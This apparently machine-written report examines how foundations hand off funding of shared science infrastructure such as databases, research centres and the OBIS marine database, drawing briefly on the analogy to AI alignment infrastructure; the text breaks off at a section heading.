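# Exit Strategies and Handoffs in Philanthropic Funding of Science Infrastructure

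## Why foundations leave and what has to be handed over

An exit strategy, in the philanthropic funding of science, is a funder's plan for ending its support of a project without ending the project. Funders need one mostly for infrastructure, meaning resources that many researchers share and that cost money every year, such as databases, archives, instruments and software tools. Foundations often pay to start such resources but seldom intend to pay for them indefinitely. An exit is the end of a funder's support, whether planned or unplanned. A handoff is the transfer of a project's costs, operation or control from its first funder to a successor. There can be three different successors, because one body may pay for the project, another run it and a third govern it.

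### Infrastructure has no last day

A research project ends once the team has spent the grant and published, and keeping the paper available then costs almost nothing. Part of the difficulty with infrastructure is that it often starts as such a project. *Managing the life cycle of a portfolio of open data resources* (Gabella, Duvaud and Durinx, 2021) describes the usual path at the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, a non-profit that maintains biological databases and software. A research project yields a proof of concept, the prototype matures, and if it succeeds, other scientists come to rely on it. Nothing in that sequence sets an end date, so somebody has to keep paying until scientists no longer need the resource and the institute can archive it.

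Gabella and colleagues note that grants are often shorter than the period a resource has to plan for. *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker, 2018) cites a survey of more than 200 database providers in which over 90% had secured less than three years of funding.

Most of the operating cost (the yearly cost of keeping a resource running) is for staff. The Swiss institute spends close to CHF 11 million a year on its resources, or about 75 full-time positions. The Swiss state supplies CHF 6.5 million of that, and the country's universities contribute roughly another 24 positions. The staff check entries, repair software and answer users' questions, and when they leave, the resource starts to lose value even if the server stays on. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* uses the term "zombie databases" for sites that nobody maintains after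 the first publication. Names in the field change, links to other databases break, and the contents slowly become inaccurate. An old database that looks current can then mislead people, while an old paper remains a fair record of what was found at the time.

### Four reasons to leave

Some exits are planned from the start. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation backed the Census of Marine Life as a ten-year programme that ended in 2010, so the census's database, the Ocean Biodiversity Information System, needed another home. Other exits follow a change of strategy. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would leave nuclear security, where it had supported university research centres for decades. Foundations can also close. The Whitaker Foundation, which had built up biomedical engineering at American universities, spent its capital and shut in 2006.

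The remaining reason is that upkeep outgrows the grant budget. If a foundation starts one resource a year, each costing $1 million a year to run, and never stops funding any of them, after ten years it will be spending $10 million a year before it starts anything new. Public funders face the same problem. In the best-known example, the US National Human Genome Research Institute told nine databases in 2016 to find new funding models by 2020.

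Users can sometimes delay an exit. *Disappearing repositories* (Strecker, Pampel and colleagues, 2023) lists three biology databases whose users campaigned publicly when funding was at risk. All three were still operating when the paper appeared. But a campaign needs a large and vocal group of users, and it doesn't settle who pays in the long run.

The reason for leaving affects how much warning the project gets. A ten-year programme or a planned closure gives the staff years to look for a successor, while a change of strategy may take them by surprise.

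### Paying, running and controlling

A handoff has to settle who pays the yearly bill, who does the work, and who decides what the resource is for, who may use it and when it closes. The history of the Neptune Sandbox database of marine plankton fossils, at the Museum für Naturkunde in Berlin, suggests that funding alone doesn't settle the rest. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology’s digital databases* (Dowding, Dunne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had funding in 16 of the years since 1990 and depended on a single expert for its maintenance. It had no dedicated technical support. A cyberattack on the museum cut off the community's access, and the recovery now relies partly on copies that other people had stored elsewhere.

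There are four main paths to a successor. With membership fees, the organisations that use a resource share its operating cost. In a takeover by a public agency, a government or intergovernmental body makes the resource part of its own work. Absorption means that the host institution (the university, museum or institute that houses the project and employs its staff) accepts the resource as its own responsibility. A permanent endowment is invested capital whose returns pay the operating cost indefinitely. In their simplest forms they answer the three questions like this:

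| Path | Who pays | Who runs it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | The universities, libraries or laboratories that use it | Usually the existing team | Often a board on which members have votes |
| Takeover by a public agency | Governments, through the agency's budget or voluntary contributions | Agency staff, or another team on the agency's behalf | The agency and the governments behind it |
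| Absorption by a host institution | The host's own budget, often with outside help | The host's employees | The host's management |
| Permanent endowment | Investment returns | Left open | Whoever the endowment's terms name |

Real cases combine rows of the table. Cornell University ran arXiv, the server where physicists and computer scientists post their papers, while other institutions and a foundation shared the cost. The gap in the last row also exists in practice, because an endowment supplies money but someone still has to employ the staff and make the decisions.

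The organisation that controls a resource can close it even when it still has money. Strecker and colleagues looked for the reasons behind 191 closures of research data repositories, which are archives where scientists deposit datasets, but found a reason for only 71. In 37 cases the operating organisation had reorganised or considered the mission complete, and in 27 the funding had been cut. This ranking is uncertain because 120 closures remain unexplained, and operators may well prefer to announce a reorganisation rather than admit that the money ran out. Still, a foundation that arranges only for continued funding does not address a common cause of closure.

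### What happens without a successor

The most quoted figure comes from *Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015), which examined the survival of 326 public biological databases on the web over 18 years. Over 60% had died and another 14% were archives that were no longer updated, which leaves about a quarter, some 80 databases, alive and still updated. Strecker and colleagues cite the same study as finding that 7% had migrated to new sites.

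That death rate is apparently not peculiar to one sample. Imker identified 1,727 molecular biology databases that the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* had presented in its annual database issue between 1991 and 2016, and tested their web addresses by hand. Of those that first appeared between 1991 and 2001, only 39.5% still worked 15 to 25 years later. This was a favoured group, because the journal selected for quality and warned senior authors that if they neglected their databases, it would refuse their next papers in the issue.

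Meanwhile, about 104 new databases debuted there each year. Losses levelled off among the oldest databases, for which Imker offers two possible explanations. The stock of permanent databases may be growing slowly, or there may be room for only about a hundred from this population, so that an old one must go whenever a new one becomes established. The second explanation would be bad news for anyone planning a handoff, since it would mean that successors are scarce. The data aren't yet sufficient to tell which is right.

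A much lower figure, 6.2%, also circulates. It is the share of the 3,069 repositories in re3data, an international registry, represented by the 191 closures that Strecker and colleagues studied. The percentage is a poor guide to the chance that a given repository will reach its twentieth year, because it covers repositories of every age at one point in time, including many young ones, and the registry began only in 2012. Among closed repositories with known opening and closing dates, the median age at closure was 12 years.

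The record looks worse in palaeontology. Dowding and colleagues surveyed 118 open databases that scientists run themselves and found that nearly half became inactive within five years, about the length of many large research grants. (The paper's abstract and text disagree about survival beyond ten years, so the five-year figure is safer.) The timing suggests that databases may have closed because their grants ended, though the survey didn't trace each closure to the end of a grant. The survey also excluded every database affiliated with a state body, including state-funded museums and geological surveys, so it would have missed any that such a body had taken over. This probably makes the losses look heavier than they are across the whole field.

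*Creating a specialist protein resource network* records that Gert Vriend, who created and ran the protein database GPCRDB, told colleagues not to start a database unless they could maintain it for at least ten years. Dowding and colleagues found that over 80% of the palaeontologists' databases were gone within ten years, so by Vriend's rule most should never have been built. That seems too harsh, since some builders only intended theirs for short-term use. Foundations could more easily borrow his advice that database builders collaborate, because a collaborator may offer an exit later.

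Not every closure is a loss. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions*, a review of databases on how small molecules attach to proteins, found that 26 of 79 were completely unavailable. Some had closed because another database already covered the same material, but in many other cases the information was gone, and rebuilding it would take time and money.

The data can also outlive the service. Among the 191 closed repositories, 84 named another repository that had taken their data, and 23 kept up some limited access, often little more than a page of files to download. Strecker and colleagues found neither for the remaining 90 (47%), so those data may be lost. In three cases the receiving repository later closed as well, and in one of those the data could not be traced any further.

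### What the survivors had in common

Most of the databases that Attwood and colleagues found still running after 18 years mattered to their institution's main work and received core support from it. This doesn't necessarily mean that finding an institution to adopt a database will keep it running, though Gabella and colleagues come close to giving that advice when they write that resources anchored in institutions are more likely to survive because the support is continuous.

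The study can't carry that conclusion. Attwood and colleagues observed which databases lived, and nobody had decided by lottery which ones would get an institution's money. Institutions choose, and they presumably choose databases that scientists already use. Imker's figures show how much this could matter. When Imker sorted the databases into four bands by citations, 80% of those in the top band were still available, against 61% in the third and 44% in the bottom one. A heavily used database might have found a payer with or without its host. The influence could also run the other way, because a database that lasts for 15 years has had time to become central to the institute around it. (Citations have a similar weakness: a dead database stops earning them.)

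Institutional support very probably helps, if only because it pays the staff, but how much it helps is unknown. Finding out would require comparing databases with similar use but different backing, or tracking what happened to databases after a host withdrew for reasons unrelated to the database's quality. Until someone does that, a foundation shouldn't expect a move into a university to make a little-used archive as likely to last as the databases that have survived with institutional support.

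In a 2020 follow-up, Imker examined who was supporting the surviving databases. Imker started with 105 databases that had been online for more than 15 years. By March 2018, twelve of them had shut down or no longer worked properly. Imker then kept only those whose teams had published an update at least five years after the debut, so that the acknowledgements would show who paid for upkeep, not just construction. That left 67 databases, of which 63 named their funders.

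Of the 63 databases, 59 named at least one government funder, and 34 named only government funders. The US National Institutes of Health funded 29 and the European Commission 13. Twelve named philanthropies, but just two relied on philanthropy alone. Twenty-four databases, or 38%, named only one funder, so a database can last a long time even while it is vulnerable to losing its sole source of funding.

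Even in these successful cases, the organization that paid for a database was often not the one that ran it. Universities ran 27 of the 67 databases, government bodies ran 23, and non-profits, consortia, companies and a learned society ran the other 17. No university had more than two, while the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental institute, had eight. A foundation with several databases to hand over would therefore probably need several universities or one large public institute.

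These figures count acknowledgements, not money. Scientists often leave their own employer out of the acknowledgements, so the counts may well understate how much universities pay for. The sample also includes only databases that survived, so it can't show that government money kept them running, since many of those that closed may have had it too.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Alignment infrastructure is the shared resources for that research, including evaluation software, access to models and computing power, forums, training programmes and independent evaluators, which are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or check its safety claims. Private donors paid to start much of it. Like foundations that fund databases, these donors support work with no clear end, because new models keep needing new tests.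 They too will have to settle who pays for each resource, who runs it and who controls it after they leave. Government funding supported 59 of the 63 long-lived databases, but it may not be available for alignment infrastructure.

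## Membership fees paid by a consortium of users

Membership fees are an obvious option when a foundation leaves and no government is ready to take over, because the users already depend on the resource and modest fees from a few hundred of them could pay the staff. But most users would prefer that someone else pay, and they can keep using an open resource without paying while they wait to see whether someone does.

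### The free-rider problem

Free riding means using a shared resource without paying towards it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of this difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It concerns public goods, which are hard to keep anyone from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. A member of a large group gets the good whether or not they contribute, so a self-interested member lets the others pay. If the others reason the same way, the group never gets the good, even though every member would have been better off with it.

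Small groups do better because one member may gain enough to pay alone. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives the example of a company that raises its industry's price by cutting its own output. If a 1% cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4%, a company with more than about a quarter of the market gains even if it makes the entire cut itself. Its smaller rivals get the higher price without cutting their output. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

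Cameron Neylon, who studies research communication, applied the argument to scholarly infrastructure. In *Squaring Circles*, Neylon argues that repositories for data, articles and code come very close to being public goods, and that a resource faces a difficult transition when it outgrows its small founding group. In *Sustaining Scholarly Infrastructures through Collective Action*, Neylon (2017) takes from Olson three ways for a large group to pay. Somebody can compel users to pay, usually through a tax. The resource can give contributors something that others don't get. Or the number of parties that have to agree can shrink until they behave like a small group.

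Membership schemes mostly rely on giving contributors an extra benefit, which works only while others can't get that benefit free. Scholarly societies used to pay for their collective work out of publishing surpluses. *How Scholarly Societies Solved Their Collective Action Problem* (2019) argues that this arrangement won't survive a shift to open access.

### The joining condition

Each institution can work out for itself whether to join. If it considers only its own interest, it pays when

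selective benefit + (value of the resource × change in its chance of survival) ≥ fee

A selective benefit is something only paying members receive, such as early data, votes or extra services. The value is what the institution would lose in a year without the resource. The change in the chance of survival is the difference this one institution's fee makes.

Suppose a hypothetical database costs $1 million a year to run and is worth $4 million a year to its users, which are either ten large institutions or 500 small ones. In both cases, the users share the cost and the value equally. In this example, losing a tenth of the budget lowers the database's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and smaller losses lower it in proportion.

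| | Each of 10 large members | Each of 500 small members |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Value of the resource | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| Change in chance of survival | 20 points | 0.4 points |
| Value × change | $80,000 | $32 |
| Selective benefit needed | $20,000 | $1,968 |

A large institution gets back 80% of its fee because paying it makes the database more likely to survive, so early data worth $20,000 would be enough to make it join. A small institution gets back only $32 of its $2,000 fee this way, so it needs a private benefit worth almost the whole fee, although in both cases users value the database at four times its cost.

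With *n* equal members, the fee is $1 million/*n*, the value is $4 million/*n* and the change in survival is 2/*n*. The survival term therefore covers 8/*n* of the fee. If there are eight or fewer members, they would pay even without a selective benefit. With fifty members, the survival term covers only 16% of the fee.

The proportional assumption matters because the operator could instead say it will close the database unless all ten large institutions sign. If they believe it, each compares $400,000 with $100,000 and pays, since any one refusal would end the service. The same threat has little effect on 500 small users if the operator needs only 400 of them, because each expects the total to land well above or well below 400 whether or not it signs.

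Grouping the small users into consortia helps more. If they formed ten national consortia of fifty laboratories each, the figures in the large-member column would apply to each consortium. Neylon's third route works this way. But each consortium still has to collect from its fifty laboratories, and they can free ride on one another unless a ministry or a central library budget pays.

Real institutions aren't this calculating, and some contribute out of goodwill, as in arXiv's membership programme. But goodwill seems a weak basis for paying staff. The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), a database on the genes of a small weed that plant biologists use as a model, once tried voluntary sponsorship from companies. According to *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016), its staff concluded from this that voluntary payment always brings in less than required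 payment and penalises those who pay.

### Setting up the fees

A database that charges fees must decide whom to charge. The Dryad repository charges authors or publishers when they deposit data, and everyone reads for free. This can work when deposits are numerous and cheap to process. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, an archive of social science data, charges its members for access instead. The Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes lets academics browse its pages for free but charges them for bulk downloads. TAIR chose to charge for access. Its staff enter most of the data themselves, so a deposit fee would have raised little and discouraged the few researchers who submit any.

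TAIR based its subscription fees on use. Publishers often price by the size of a university, but Reiser and colleagues found that size predicted use poorly. Dartmouth College, for example, used TAIR heavily, while the much larger Florida State University used it little. TAIR counted a year of visits from 685 academic and non-profit institutions and sorted the institutions into four tiers. To set each price, it started by multiplying a subscriber's share of total use by the revenue it needed. Consortia and countries got a discount, partly because a single large contract takes less work than many small ones. Companies paid according to their revenue. Librarians disliked the usage tiers because the price could change from year to year, so TAIR offered multi-year contracts at a fixed price.

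Subscription rates by tier were roughly what one would expect from the joining condition. By October 2015, 26 institutions had subscribed in the heaviest-use tier, where TAIR had originally placed 57 (46%). In the lightest-use tier, 46 of 456 had subscribed (10%), though light users may also have been content with the free pages. These shares exclude institutions covered by a national or consortium subscription, so actual coverage was higher.

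Small members pay when they can't get what they need otherwise. Crossref, the membership organisation through which publishers register permanent identifiers for their articles, gets most of its revenue from its smallest and largest tiers, and the smallest tier has grown fastest. Small publishers join because they need identifiers, not to save Crossref from closing.

Votes are another selective benefit, and they partly determine who controls the consortium. In the Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), members choose the research projects that their fees support. Under NSF's *Joining a Center*, a full member has one vote, and members paying reduced fees usually have a fraction of one. An organisation can buy several memberships but never have more than two votes. The cap stops the richest member from buying control, but it also gives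 that member less reason to pay for a third membership.

Until membership fees cover operating costs, someone else has to pay the staff, and the scheme adds costs of its own. TAIR needed licences, lawyers, a system for tracking accounts, and software that could recognise subscribers and still let everyone else see a few pages. In 2015 the Sloan Foundation paid for a new version of that software that other databases could also use. A foundation that doesn't want to fund operating costs indefinitely may find this kind of grant easier to make.

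### What the Sloan survey, ORCID and TAIR sold

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which maps the sky with a telescope in New Mexico, gave universities and institutes that paid to join a share in its governance and access to its data before the public release. Early access is worth a lot to a department because astronomers compete to publish first, while outsiders only have to wait. The paying institutions are also relatively few and large, closer to the ten members in the worked example than to the 500.

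The survey is only a partial case of exit, however, because the Sloan Foundation remained among the funders of its fifth phase, alongside the member institutions. The fees spread the cost without replacing the foundation's money. The model also needs a steady supply of new observations, since a finished archive has no early data to sell.

ORCID keeps its data open and sells services based on them. It gives researchers permanent identifiers to distinguish authors who share a name. Volunteers from publishers and research organisations set it up as a non-profit in August 2010, with start-up loans from publishers as well as grants and sponsorships, according to ORCID (2022). Researchers register for free, while universities, publishers and other organisations pay, mainly to connect their own systems to the registry. ORCID bases its fees on the size of the organisation and the benefits it gets,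 and rules out discounts for individual organisations (*How we set our membership fees*).

ORCID's membership grew by 20% in 2018 and passed 1,000, according to *ORCID Releases 2018 Annual Report* (Price, 2019). Its management was then forecasting that fees would cover costs in the second quarter of 2019, almost nine years after incorporation. Loans can cover the shortfall during such a long transition, but unlike grants they leave a debt for later members to repay.

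ORCID has looked secure since then, at least by its own account. In its *POSI Self-Assessment* (2024) against a set of principles for open scholarly infrastructure, it gave itself high marks for aiming at surpluses and reserves and for using time-limited money only on time-limited work. It counted 125 new organisations in its annual report for 2025 and described its financial position as its strongest ever.

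TAIR had much less time. The NSF had funded it almost alone since 1999. In 2009 its staff learned that the grant would shrink by 25% a year and end in 2013. The four who remained founded a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging in January 2014, with companies first and academics later. Within a year annualised subscription revenue reached $860,000, and 98% of academic institutions renewed. Reiser and colleagues describe the database as self-sustaining at that point, and note that revenue was approaching TAIR's annual budget in 1999. (Prices had risen in between, so the same sum bought less.)

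Charging for subscriptions meant delaying open access by a year. TAIR updates its curated data weekly for subscribers and releases them to everyone in quarterly batches once they are a year old. It still releases one large set, the standardised descriptions of what each gene does, free every month. Other databases kept importing the year-old releases, and the number of outside researchers submitting annotations rose from 97 in the year before academics had to subscribe to 123 in the year after.

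In August 2025, twelve years into the scheme, TAIR's subscribers were 220 institutions, ten consortia, 517 individuals, five companies and one country. *Recent major changes to TAIR* reports that revenue is enough to keep curating, though at a lower rate than at the peak of NSF funding.

TAIR could probably break even so quickly because it already had over 60,000 users a month and no close substitute, whereas ORCID had to build a registry and persuade people to use it before it had much to sell. Reiser and colleagues warn that subscriptions may not suit databases with few users, or new databases, where charging early could slow the growth of the user community. So a foundation that starts a new resource and hopes for membership fees should expect to keep funding it alongside those fees for years.

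### Research centres after the grant

The best survival data come from the NSF's Industry–University centres. They are university research groups whose members, mostly companies, pay an annual fee and share the results. The fee was usually $30,000 to $50,000 when Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues (2012), in *Research Center Sustainability and Survival*, described the programme. NSF support lasted five years, with a possible second five, and the agency told centres from the start that they would have to live without it. (In 2026 the programme was active but NSF was not accepting new proposals.)

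Lindsey McGowen followed up all 70 centres whose NSF support had ended by 2010. More than 75% were still operating a year after their support ended, and roughly two-thirds were operating at the time of the study. Some had run without NSF support for 20 to 25 years. The surviving centres didn't differ significantly from currently NSF-funded centres in income or in numbers of projects, members or graduates.

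The two-thirds figure is far better than the record of the biological databases, of which only about a quarter were still running and up to date after 18 years, but the comparison favours the centres. NSF expected each centre to raise at least $300,000 in membership fees while the grant was still running. The average multi-university centre received about $220,000 a year from NSF, so centres usually lost less than half of their budget when the agency left. Members also got research results and patent rights that outsiders didn't. The centres had charged fees from the beginning, so their survival is weak evidence of how a free database would fare if it started charging only as its funder left.

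Some centres never reached a planned exit. Gray and colleagues report that 12% left the programme before the end of their first five-year award and another 26% before completing ten years, although a few of these left for better funding. Three factors predicted survival: whether the centre finished its first award, its budget in its last NSF year, and how much American companies spent on research that year. Together they explained about half of the variation. The third factor means that a centre's survival depended partly on the state of the economy when its grant ended.

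In another NSF programme, a 2010 survey of 31 Engineering Research Centers whose grants had ended found that over 80% were still operating. However, the ERC Association's *Life After NSF* reports that most had less money, fewer staff and fewer industrial sponsors.

In *Industry-University Research Centers*, Gray, Lindblad and Rudolph (2001) analysed questionnaires from 249 company representatives at 39 centres to study why members stay or leave. Professional networking, the relevance of the research and the quality of the administration predicted whether a member renewed. Networking and relevant research are selective benefits. Administration is easier to overlook, but it played a large part in the closures that Gray and colleagues traced.

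One chemistry-oriented centre shrank from 19 members at the end of its fifteenth year to eight at the end of its nineteenth. The 2001 recession hurt its members badly, but those that left most often blamed disorder in the centre's management. It is fairly clear that this disorder began when the host university stopped paying for an administrative assistant, an accountant and part of the director's salary. The director then left, and a series of interim directors followed.

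A second centre still had 20 voting members willing to pay when it closed, but hardly anyone to run it. Its founding director had gone. The successor got no relief from other academic duties and handed the leadership to a half-time administrator, who then left as well. Nobody took charge of the next NSF proposal, and the office fell behind in billing members.

In a third case, the members wanted exclusive benefits, which a consortium couldn't give them. A biotechnology centre charged $75,000 a year, and within two years it went from five members to two. Scientists at one company recommended joining, but its lawyers refused because shared research might overlap with the company's own patent claims. Another company decided against joining and a month later signed a $500,000 exclusive agreement with one of the centre's universities. A benefit that every competitor also receives may be worth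 little to a company, and this problem could recur with fees paid by AI companies.

Even the one thriving centre in the same study had high turnover. It had about 20 members in a typical year but some 60 over its first 27 years, as companies merged, left or disappeared. Its directors kept visiting prospective members and speaking at conferences abroad to replace those it lost. A budget for a fee-funded resource should include this recruitment as an operating cost.

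### Users who cannot pay

Fees can shut out researchers who can't afford them, which is a serious objection to charging for a resource that a foundation built for everyone. TAIR's usage figures are partly reassuring. Sessions fell by about 2%, from 401,471 to 392,242, between matching periods in the autumns of 2013 and 2015, while page views rose. But these totals don't show who stopped using TAIR, and more use in a country with a national subscription could easily hide a decline in places without one. In September 2015, only about half of the network addresses that reached TAIR belonged to subscribing institutions.

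Waivers are the simplest remedy. TAIR gives free access to the lowest-income countries and to students whose courses use it. This costs little when the recipients wouldn't have paid anyway. These waivers don't help a poorly funded laboratory in a middle-income country, which has to buy an individual subscription or make do with the free pages and older data. ORCID says its Global Participation Fund supported two new consortia in Africa in 2025. Such a fund can reach organisations that a fixed fee would exclude, but it needs continued funding.

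Releasing data for free after a delay helps everyone who can wait, but the right delay is hard to choose because subscribers pay to avoid it. If TAIR cut its delay from a year to a month, many laboratories would presumably stop subscribing. With a one-year delay and quarterly releases, the databases that reuse TAIR's free data can be up to 15 months behind.

National subscriptions come closest to restoring open access, though only within one country. A single payment covers every academic there, including students and small laboratories that would never have subscribed themselves. But the seller gives a discount and becomes dangerously dependent on the buyer. China and Switzerland supplied 27% of TAIR's subscription revenue in 2015. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* still attributes 25% to a few national subscriptions, and by August 2025 only one remained. When a country cancels,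 all its researchers lose access to the newest data at once, and TAIR has to win them back one university at a time.

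## Takeover by a public agency

A government can make people pay through taxes, which avoids the free riding that makes membership fees hard to collect. A foundation that funds an open resource with no obvious fee-payers may therefore hope that a public agency will take it over. But the agency may agree without having the money or staff to run it.

### From private seed to public responsibility

A takeover usually starts with a foundation paying for early work that no agency would yet approve. If the work succeeds, government scientists or ministries want the result. An agency offers to take it over, the two sides negotiate where it will be housed and what it will cost, and the agency's governing body approves the transfer.

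After that vote, the agency still has to put the operating cost into its budget, create posts and appoint people to them. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeeded, so it makes sense to check each one separately.

A formal mandate means the governing body has decided to make the resource part of the agency's work. Without one, a director can drop a database that a sympathetic predecessor took on.

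An agency pays for a line in its recurring budget from money it expects to receive every year. It normally carries that cost into its next budget unless someone decides to cut it, whereas a project grant ends unless someone wins another. Extrabudgetary funding, which is voluntary or project money given to a public body outside its regular budget, doesn't continue by default in this way, even when governments supply it.

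Permanent posts matter because an agency can spend a programme's budget on meetings, travel and short contracts. As with the biological databases, people who know the resource well do most of the work, and they are hard to replace every two or three years.

The last test is authority to fill the posts. A resource with a mandate, a budget and an approved post can still have nobody doing the job, because the person who signs appointments works elsewhere in the organisation and has other priorities. If an agency pays an outside body to run the resource, the tests for posts and hiring apply to that body.

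If a resource passes all four tests, ending it would take a deliberate decision, though legislatures can still cut its budget. The same tests can be applied to government AI institutes that might take over alignment infrastructure.

### A telescope mirror and four crop centres

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile was designed to photograph the whole southern sky every few nights. Its 8.4-metre main mirror took years to cast and polish, and NSF releases construction money only after a long series of reviews. In January 2008 a charitable fund set up by the software developer Charles Simonyi and his wife gave $20 million, and Bill Gates gave another $10 million. The University of Arizona cast the mirror that year.

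NSF had been paying for design work since 2005 and approved construction in August 2014 with a budget of $473 million. The US Department of Energy committed about $168 million for the camera. Private and public money had both funded the project for more than six years before construction began. The two gifts came to less than 5% of the agencies' combined commitment.

The agencies had their own reasons to want the telescope. In 2010 a national survey of astronomers' priorities ranked it first among large ground-based projects, and the Department of Energy's physicists wanted it to study dark energy. The early mirror shortened the schedule and removed a technical risk. It's hard to say how much this mattered compared with the ranking, which alone would presumably have advanced the project somewhat.

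Rubin was also an easy case in one respect, because the donors paid for equipment and never for operations. The agencies could therefore plan the operating cost before there was any staff to take over. The main survey is meant to last ten years, a more limited commitment than keeping an archive open indefinitely.

The crop research centres already had staff and yearly bills when governments began funding them. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960. Ford gave roughly $7 million, mainly for buildings, and Rockefeller supplied scientists and paid much of the operating cost. Centres in Mexico, Nigeria and Colombia followed. By the end of the decade each foundation was spending about $3 million a year on the four centres, which had plans that would cost much more.

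By then they also had results that governments wanted. New varieties of wheat and rice had raised harvests across parts of Asia in the late 1960s, when officials feared famine. In April 1969 the foundations met the heads of aid agencies in Bellagio, Italy, and in May 1971 the World Bank and two UN agencies launched the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR). Its members, mostly governments and development banks, pledged money to the centres each year, with pledges of about $20 million in 1972 and more than $100 million in 1980.

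Ford and Rockefeller joined the group as donors, so the centres never had a year when the foundation money stopped. The oldest centre had relied mainly on the two foundations for eleven years. Their share then shrank as governments joined and total funding grew. The centres kept their own boards and continued to hire their own scientists.

### The ocean commission's offer

The Ocean Biodiversity Information System (OBIS) collects records of where and when people have observed marine species. It began as the Ocean Biogeographic Information System, the database of the Census of Marine Life, a $650 million project that the Sloan Foundation helped to fund until 2010. A small secretariat at Rutgers University in New Jersey ran the central database. Regional centres, fourteen of them by 2009, gathered data at their own expense.

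Geoffrey Holland, a former chairman of UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, gave the fullest account of the planned handoff in a business plan for the commission's member states, *Ocean Biogeographic Information System (OBIS) Programme Proposal* (Holland, 2009). He estimated that the regional centres contributed well over $1 million, more than twice the $500,000 that Sloan was paying towards OBIS in 2009. Much of the network therefore did not depend on the foundation's money.

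In April 2008, more than two and a half years before Sloan's support was due to end, the commission's executive secretary offered to explore a home for OBIS at the first meeting of the database's governing board in Rome. The commission had spent decades collecting data on the ocean's physics but had little on its biology. Governments needed biological data to manage fisheries and for a planned UN assessment of the seas.

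The two sides then had to decide where to place OBIS. Experts who met in Ostend, Belgium, in November 2008 rejected a simple cooperation agreement because it wouldn't secure the database's future. They preferred a separate programme, and so did the OBIS board, which feared that scientists would drift away if OBIS became just another data service. The committee of the commission's existing data programme, the International Oceanographic Data and Information Exchange (IODE), wanted OBIS inside IODE so that the two could share experts and resources. In June 2009 the commission's Assembly adopted OBIS as an IODE project.

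There were clear warnings about money before the vote. According to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's report on the Ostend meeting, *Workshop on Collaboration Between IOC and OBIS Towards the Long-term Management* (2009), UNESCO's regular budget supplied only about a third of the commission's funds. The executive secretary told the OBIS board that the 2008–2009 budget had no money for an OBIS officer and that getting it from UNESCO later would be difficult. Holland thought a request to UNESCO was unlikely to succeed in the short term and that OBIS could "atrophy" without lasting commitments from member states.

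### Three budgets for one database

Holland's plan set out three levels of funding:

| Level | New money per year | What OBIS could do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Little or none | Keep the existing records safe and available through another database, with no central secretariat |
| Medium | $150,000–200,000 | Employ a programme officer, check data and work with other organisations |
| Optimal | $300,000–400,000 | Add scientific, technical and administrative staff, seek out new data and run training |

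The medium and optimal levels also needed a host institution to provide offices and computing, which Rutgers valued at $300,000 a year. At the minimal level, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which covers both land and marine species, could make the records available. Several copies of the records already existed. So the data were probably safe whatever the Assembly decided, and the main purpose of the handoff was to keep the staff and network that added new records.

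The plan also estimated where the money for full operation would come from, in thousands of dollars:

| Source | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan Foundation | 500 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Commission's regular funds | 0 | 17.5 | 30 | 35 |
| Trust fund for voluntary gifts | 0 | 17 | 237 | 237 |
| Host institution, in kind | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Other help, mostly in kind | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |

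From 2012 the commission's regular funds would cover about 5% of the cost. The plan relied on voluntary gifts to replace most of Sloan's cash, and those gifts had to rise from $17,000 to $237,000 in the year Sloan's payments stopped. Sloan halved its payment for 2010, which gave OBIS a short taper but also meant that it couldn't keep its support staff beyond the end of 2009, a year before the foundation's exit.

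Besides a mandate, the plan's draft resolution proposed a temporary programme officer and a request to UNESCO for a permanent post, if possible from 2012–2013. It also urged member states to pay into the trust fund but did not commit any of them to a specific amount.

### The money after the vote

The first gifts arrived in 2010 from Australia, Brazil and Canada. They paid for a contract through Rutgers that kept Edward Vanden Berghe, the database's executive director, working on it. NSF, an agency of one member state, also made an emergency award to keep OBIS running during the transition, while the commission was asking all member states to contribute.

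In the autumn of 2011, UNESCO's members admitted Palestine, and the United States, UNESCO's largest contributor, stopped paying its 22% share of the regular budget because American law forbade the payments. A year later, the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *IODE Steering Group for OBIS (SG-OBIS), second session* (2012) described the decision as a threat to all of the commission's programmes and said that OBIS relied almost completely on extrabudgetary funding.

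Rutgers had its own problems and couldn't afford to set up the project office. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Progress and Status of the Ocean Biogeographic Information System, 2013* (2013) reports that the commission moved the management of OBIS to its IODE office in Ostend and kept a contract with Rutgers for technical support. A European Union project called iMarine, which ran for 30 months from November 2011, made it possible to hire a coordinator, Ward Appeltans, in May 2012. He was hired at a lower grade than the head of office the commission had originally intended to appoint.

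On 21 May 2012 the executive secretary wrote to the member states asking for voluntary contributions to OBIS, but none of them contributed. Vanden Berghe also left, and Rutgers asked to end its contract by 31 August. The Ostend office didn't hire a data manager until May 2013, when it had enough money to keep both positions only until May 2014. UNESCO's finances also ruled out the regular post that member states had requested.

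The appeal seems to have failed because of the same free-rider problem as the membership schemes, this time among governments rather than laboratories, though some governments may also have been short of money or not got round to replying. UNESCO can make its members share costs through the compulsory dues that fund its regular budget. But OBIS was getting almost nothing from that budget, so it lacked the main financial advantage of belonging to a public agency.

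### Eleven staff and one permanent post

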